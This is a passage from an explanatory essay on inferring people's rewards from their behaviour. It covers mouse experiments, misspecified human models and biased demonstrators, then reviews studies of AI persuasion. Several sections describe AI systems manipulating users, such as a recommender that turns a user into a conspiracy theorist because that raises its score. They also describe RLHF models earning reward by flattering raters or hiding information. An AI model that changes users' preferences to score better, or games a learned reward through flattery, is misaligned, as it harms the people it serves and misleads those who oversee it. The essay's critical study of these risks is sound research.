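The improvement from 42% to 52% may exaggerate how well the newest model forecasts. In the maze experiment, the network receives the mouse's current move as well as its position. Suppose one reward function makes a left turn 90% likely and another makes a right turn 90% likely. If the mouse turns left, the network can use that move to select the first reward function and score 90%, even if it couldn't have predicted the turn. The score also keeps rising as the researchers add reward functions, so they can't use it to determine how many motives a mouse has. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because they could interpret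 them as water, home and exploration.

### The few applications to people

Sheng and colleagues also applied their model to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. With four reward functions, the model divided the recordings into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. This is weak evidence that people's values changed. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf has to grasp it before carrying it, and a single reward for getting it there would explain both actions.

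In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) inferred how much weight people give to seven quantities they might be minimizing when they reach for something. Letting the weights vary during the movement reduced the error in the predicted path by 27% on average. But one pattern of changing weights predicted the movements of different people from different starting postures. A fixed reward function could therefore still describe all these movements if it took the stage of the movement as an input.

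Neither study followed what people value over weeks or months. Doing so would be harder, because if the reward can vary, even more explanations fit the same behaviour. One remedy is to prefer the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times. To find it, the program in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* works backwards from the end of the record, extending each reward over as long a period as possible before switching to another.

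Suppose the child tidies on 27% of evenings for a month, on 88% during a month of praise, and on 15% afterwards. If the observer records only that the toys were out, he needs three reward functions and two switches between them to fit her behaviour. If he also records whether her father was praising her, praise explains the 88%, and he needs only one switch, to explain the fall from 27% to 15%. He can't tell when during the month of praise that switch happened, because he never saw how she behaved without praise that month.

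### Thirst as part of the state

A reward that switches between "thirsty" and "tired" may be a single fixed reward that depends on thirst and tiredness, as in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory. The two descriptions make the same predictions unless researchers can measure the mouse's thirst and tiredness independently. Comparing the two groups of mice supports the fixed version, because only the mice that were short of water had a map for water. A better test would be to let a mouse drink just before it enters the maze and check whether the "thirsty" mode disappears.

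Some switches may not involve a change of motive. The spout in the maze gave water at most once every 90 seconds. In the exploring mode that Ke and colleagues found, the reward at the spout was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. But a mouse that wanted only water would also have reason to leave if it knew that no more was coming for a while. A model whose state omits the time since the last drink can represent the mouse's leaving only as a change in reward.

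Zhu and colleagues found something similar in nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. The water moved to the other spout after a mouse had been choosing well for a while. They inferred three reward functions. Under "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that had just given water, left one that had not, and chose correctly 86% of the time. Under "exploration", they switched spouts whether or not they had just got water, and chose correctly 56% of the time. Under "disengaged", they stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure, and chose correctly 64% of the time. A mouse could want water equally in all three cases, but in some be less sure which spout had it or pay less attention.

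An observer might infer that the child has a "tidying" mode and a "playing" mode. If she plays mostly after nights of little sleep and tidies again once she has caught up, a fixed reward that takes tiredness as an input would describe her well. But suppose she tidies alone on 27% of evenings in January and 62% in June. If she is equally rested in both months, no quicker at tidying, and has the same beliefs about what her father expects, the observer would have good reason to think her reward had changed.

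## What follows for AI systems that learn rewards from people

Suppose an engineer builds a robot that watches the child for a month, works out what she wants, and then helps her. The robot needs a model of how her reward leads to her behaviour. The model will be wrong to some degree, because she has habits, makes mistakes and may come to want different things. Researchers call this misspecification. Some errors in the model barely affect the inferred reward, while others can reverse it. Another danger arises if the robot's own actions can change what she wants.

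### How a small error about behaviour can become a large one about reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a nearly correct model of a person is sometimes not enough to infer a nearly correct reward. They considered tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. They proved that, however small the allowed gap between assumed and real behaviour, a person could stay within it and still cause a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible.

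The person in the proof is contrived. She behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except at the precise actions the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues also found a condition that excludes such people, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make that action more likely again. When the condition holds,

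average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, and c measures how sharply the recorded actions point to one value of the reward. A better model of the person then guarantees a smaller maximum error. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

The tidying child shows why sharpness matters. Suppose the observer assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but she chooses at random on one evening in ten.

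| True value of tidying | Rate the observer expects | Her actual rate | Value the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 2.8 |

The observer's estimate of her behaviour is off by four or five percentage points in both rows, but his estimate of her reward is off by 0.3 in the top row and 2.2 in the bottom one. When somebody nearly always does the same thing, a few slips greatly change the inferred reward. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming in their formula that people answer at random 10% of the time.

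Hong and colleagues also tested their theory with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed they were experts could easily infer the wrong location. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the observer's model of the players in steps, from expert flying towards the imitation. The error in the inferred location fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model caused a huge error in the inferred reward.

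This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the reward had a single unknown number and the researchers could improve the observer's model by mixing in a copy of the behaviour it was meant to explain. An engineer who wants to know what a person values usually has no such copy labelled with the person's true reward.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by whether it gives the same ranking of policies as the true reward, or at least the same best policies. They object to measuring error by the numerical difference between the inferred and true rewards. If tidying up toys is worth 0.01 more than leaving them out, and an observer infers that it is worth 0.01 less, his error is tiny but he recommends the wrong action.

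| The observer's assumption | How the person differs from it | What he can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | Her β is different | The whole ranking of policies |
| Boltzmann rule | She follows another rule, but takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The best policies |
| She always takes the best actions | Any difference | No guarantee |
| Any of the standard models | Her discount factor is different | No guarantee |
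| Any of the standard models | Her actions have different effects from those he assumes | No guarantee |

The child who chooses at random on one evening in ten belongs in the second row. The observer misjudges how much she values tidying, but correctly infers that she prefers it. A child with a strong habit may not meet that row's condition. For a while after the praise stops, she may still tidy on most evenings, even though leaving the toys is now better for her.

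The result about discounting is more surprising, because even a tiny error can matter. Suppose the child's real discount factor is 0.89 per day and the observer assumes 0.9. He sees her tidy on 84% of evenings, so he knows that tidying is worth about 1.67 more to her than leaving the toys. One explanation that fits is that she hates tidying, at −268.33, and gets something worth 300 the next day:

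−268.33 + 0.9 × 300 = 1.67

With her real discount factor, these rewards add up to −1.33. A robot that used them to plan for her would leave the toys out.

A reward of 300 is implausible here. If the observer limited the next day's reward to between −5 and 5, the wrong discount factor would change the total by at most 0.05. This helps explain why the two groups of researchers reach such different conclusions. Hong and colleagues proved that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but their bound also depends on the largest reward allowed, and they assumed only one reward function fits the data. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and look for the worst case. They also object that Hong and colleagues never established how often log-concavity holds.

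Engineers should still take the warning about discounting seriously. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to find out afterwards which one fits the behaviour. People may also discount hyperbolically, in which case they have no constant discount factor.

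### Impatient people and beginners

An observer who knows about a person's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with various biases, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control.

Suppose one girl values praise at 2 and another values it at 8, and both value the effort of tidying at −1. If both are patient and always choose the best action, both tidy, and an observer can't tell them apart. Now suppose they are impatient and their father praises them three hours later, a delay that divides the value of praise by four. Praise is then worth 0.5 to the first girl, who leaves her toys out, and 2 to the second, who tidies. An observer who knows how impatient they are can now tell them apart, but one who thinks they are patient will wrongly conclude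 that the first girl values praise at less than 1.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of a car joining a lane of traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, and an observer tried to infer which one from her driving. A driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four, so the probability the observer gave to the true one typically stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that probability typically rose to about 50%, because she sometimes left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

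The benefit disappears when the observer has the wrong model. In the simulations, treating a biased person's errors as random could give worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough, even if the observer misjudged its strength. So an engineer who knows that people are impatient should include impatience in the model, even without knowing exactly how impatient they are. But these results came from simulated people, and real people have several biases at once.

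Treating a beginner as an expert also makes inferences about rewards less accurate. In simulations by Giles and Chan, an observer who made this mistake did little better than guessing, especially during the learner's earliest attempts. The observer's inferences improved as the learner's behaviour settled, which Giles and Chan think justifies the common habit of letting people practise before recording them.

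### When the system can change what a person wants

All these errors concern a system that only watches people. A system that also acts on them could change their reward functions, and it may score better by doing so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, he values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at +100.

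Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the system tries to maximise Bob's reward as he experiences it at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, his total reward is

−100 + 100 × (number of steps − 1)

The net reward from changing Bob is −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and 2,800 after 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he initially wanted to avoid this. It will do so even if nobody programmed it to manipulate him, because changing him raises its score. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective when they count each click as a reward, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

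A more general theorem covers people with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average reward available after the change is higher than before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but not everyone. A system that optimises only for the next click may choose clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but later makes users trust its recommendations less. A system that planned further ahead would account for this loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

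Another idea is to learn Bob's reward function once and maximise it from then on. If the engineers learn it before he has seen any conspiracy theories, the system won't show him any, but if they learn it after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing them to him. If he later returns to his old views, it will convert him again despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning the reward function every month might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

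Maximising an initial reward can also push people away from what they first wanted. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him working as one even though he was miserable.

### Why none of eight objectives is satisfactory

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that such a system could have.

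| Objective | How it scores what happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each moment | Can reward the system for changing her |
| Final reward | By what she wants at the end | Ignores any objections she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | By what she wanted at the start | Can lock in her early wishes or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | By what she would have come to want without the system | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still cause harmful influence |
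| Constrained real-time reward | By what she wants at each moment, provided the system does not alter how her wishes develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | By the next step alone | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which one is correct |
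| ParetoUD | By looking for improvements that every reward function she could have rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Bob's case is difficult because his two reward functions conflict over everything the system can do. Any objective that lets the system act has to favour one of them, and an objective that favours neither leaves it doing nothing. We can't tell from the numbers which reward function is right. If we replace conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a boy hates at first and later loves, the mathematics stays the same, but many people would approve of the influence.

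A father who praises his daughter until she likes a tidy room is influencing her reward too. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it. They think AI systems might do the same, even if no objective is right in every case.

The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designers already know how people's rewards change. They show that an objective can go wrong, but not how often it does. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how much real AI systems change people.

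### How far AI systems shift people's views

In the largest recent test of covert influence, which lasted eight weeks, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

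The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did see one still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. The chatbot's instructions were also restrained, and Velez and colleagues note that training a model to persuade could have made it more effective.

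AI is now better than skilled people at open persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with almost 7,000 people, in which AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. AI also raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers. Its advantage over debaters seemed to come from giving people more information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached debaters did equally well.

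These changes of opinion need not be changes of reward. Someone who wants less poverty might oppose basic income until a chatbot convinces her that it would reduce poverty. She would then support it without any change in what she wants from a policy. AI persuades by supplying information, which fits this explanation. To look for a change of reward, researchers would have to tell people exactly what each policy would do and check whether those who had talked to the chatbot still chose differently from those who had not.

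Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values. They had 200 adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with an AI for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The AI had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. Still, people who talked to it then gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones. This shift of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations had almost disappeared by the next task. A lasting change of reward should have survived longer, so the conversation seems instead to have changed which values people had in mind.

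Changes in whom people turn to may last longer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study of 981 people in which daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. In the paper's shorter experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one later, even if they had originally asked for a human. Some of them may have found that the AI was better at listening than they expected. In that case, their reward function would have stayed fixed while they learned how well an AI satisfied it.

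Even if only people's beliefs change, a system that maximises future use could increase that use by changing them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people who talked to an AI designed to seek a relationship became more interested in AI companionship, by about 6 percentage points, and warns that such demand could reinforce itself. A developer who trained the next version on what these users asked for would be training it partly on the effects of the previous one.

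### Where a single fixed reward is good enough

The assumption of a fixed reward is easiest to defend for short, narrow tasks, such as choosing a route, as in the Google Maps study. A driver has usually had plenty of practice at this, and a recommended turn is unlikely to change what she values. Skalse and Abate, who are pessimistic about inferring preferences in general, allow that an accurate model of behaviour may be possible in very narrow domains.

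It also helps to use a learnt reward function in the setting where the system learnt it, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour can recommend different actions in a new setting. The robot that learnt from the child's evenings at home may be useful there but misjudge what she wants at her grandmother's house.

An engineer can check most of this beforehand. If last month's choices predict people's current choices as well as last week's do, their rewards have probably not changed much. The engineer can also compare people who received the system's recommendations with people who did not, to see whether the system is changing what they choose. Both checks become harder for an assistant that someone uses for years and consults about everything, because almost any change in that person could be due to the assistant, new knowledge or growing older.

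### Learned rewards, written principles and instructions

This defence fits language models poorly because they are general assistants, but their developers have still relied heavily on a single learned reward. In standard RLHF, people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final-reward objective because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A model can then earn reward by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as well as by answering well.

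Single reward models are still used. Velez and colleagues used one to estimate how much users would like their chatbot's replies. It scored covertly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations above openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training a chatbot on that score would discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion.

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and developers train a reward model on its judgements. These judgements replace some human ratings, but the result is still a learned reward. Companies disclose few details, so it's hard for outsiders to tell how much of the latest models' training depends on such a reward.

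OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies more on what people say they want. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. A model that follows instructions doesn't have to infer everything from past choices, and a user who changes her mind can say so. But the document only describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and developers still need some form of training to produce it.

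Instructions can also conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, it can't help her resist temptation, but if it sticks to the earlier one, she can't change her mind. Alice could make the choice easier by saying at the start what should count as a real change of mind, such as repeating the request a day later.
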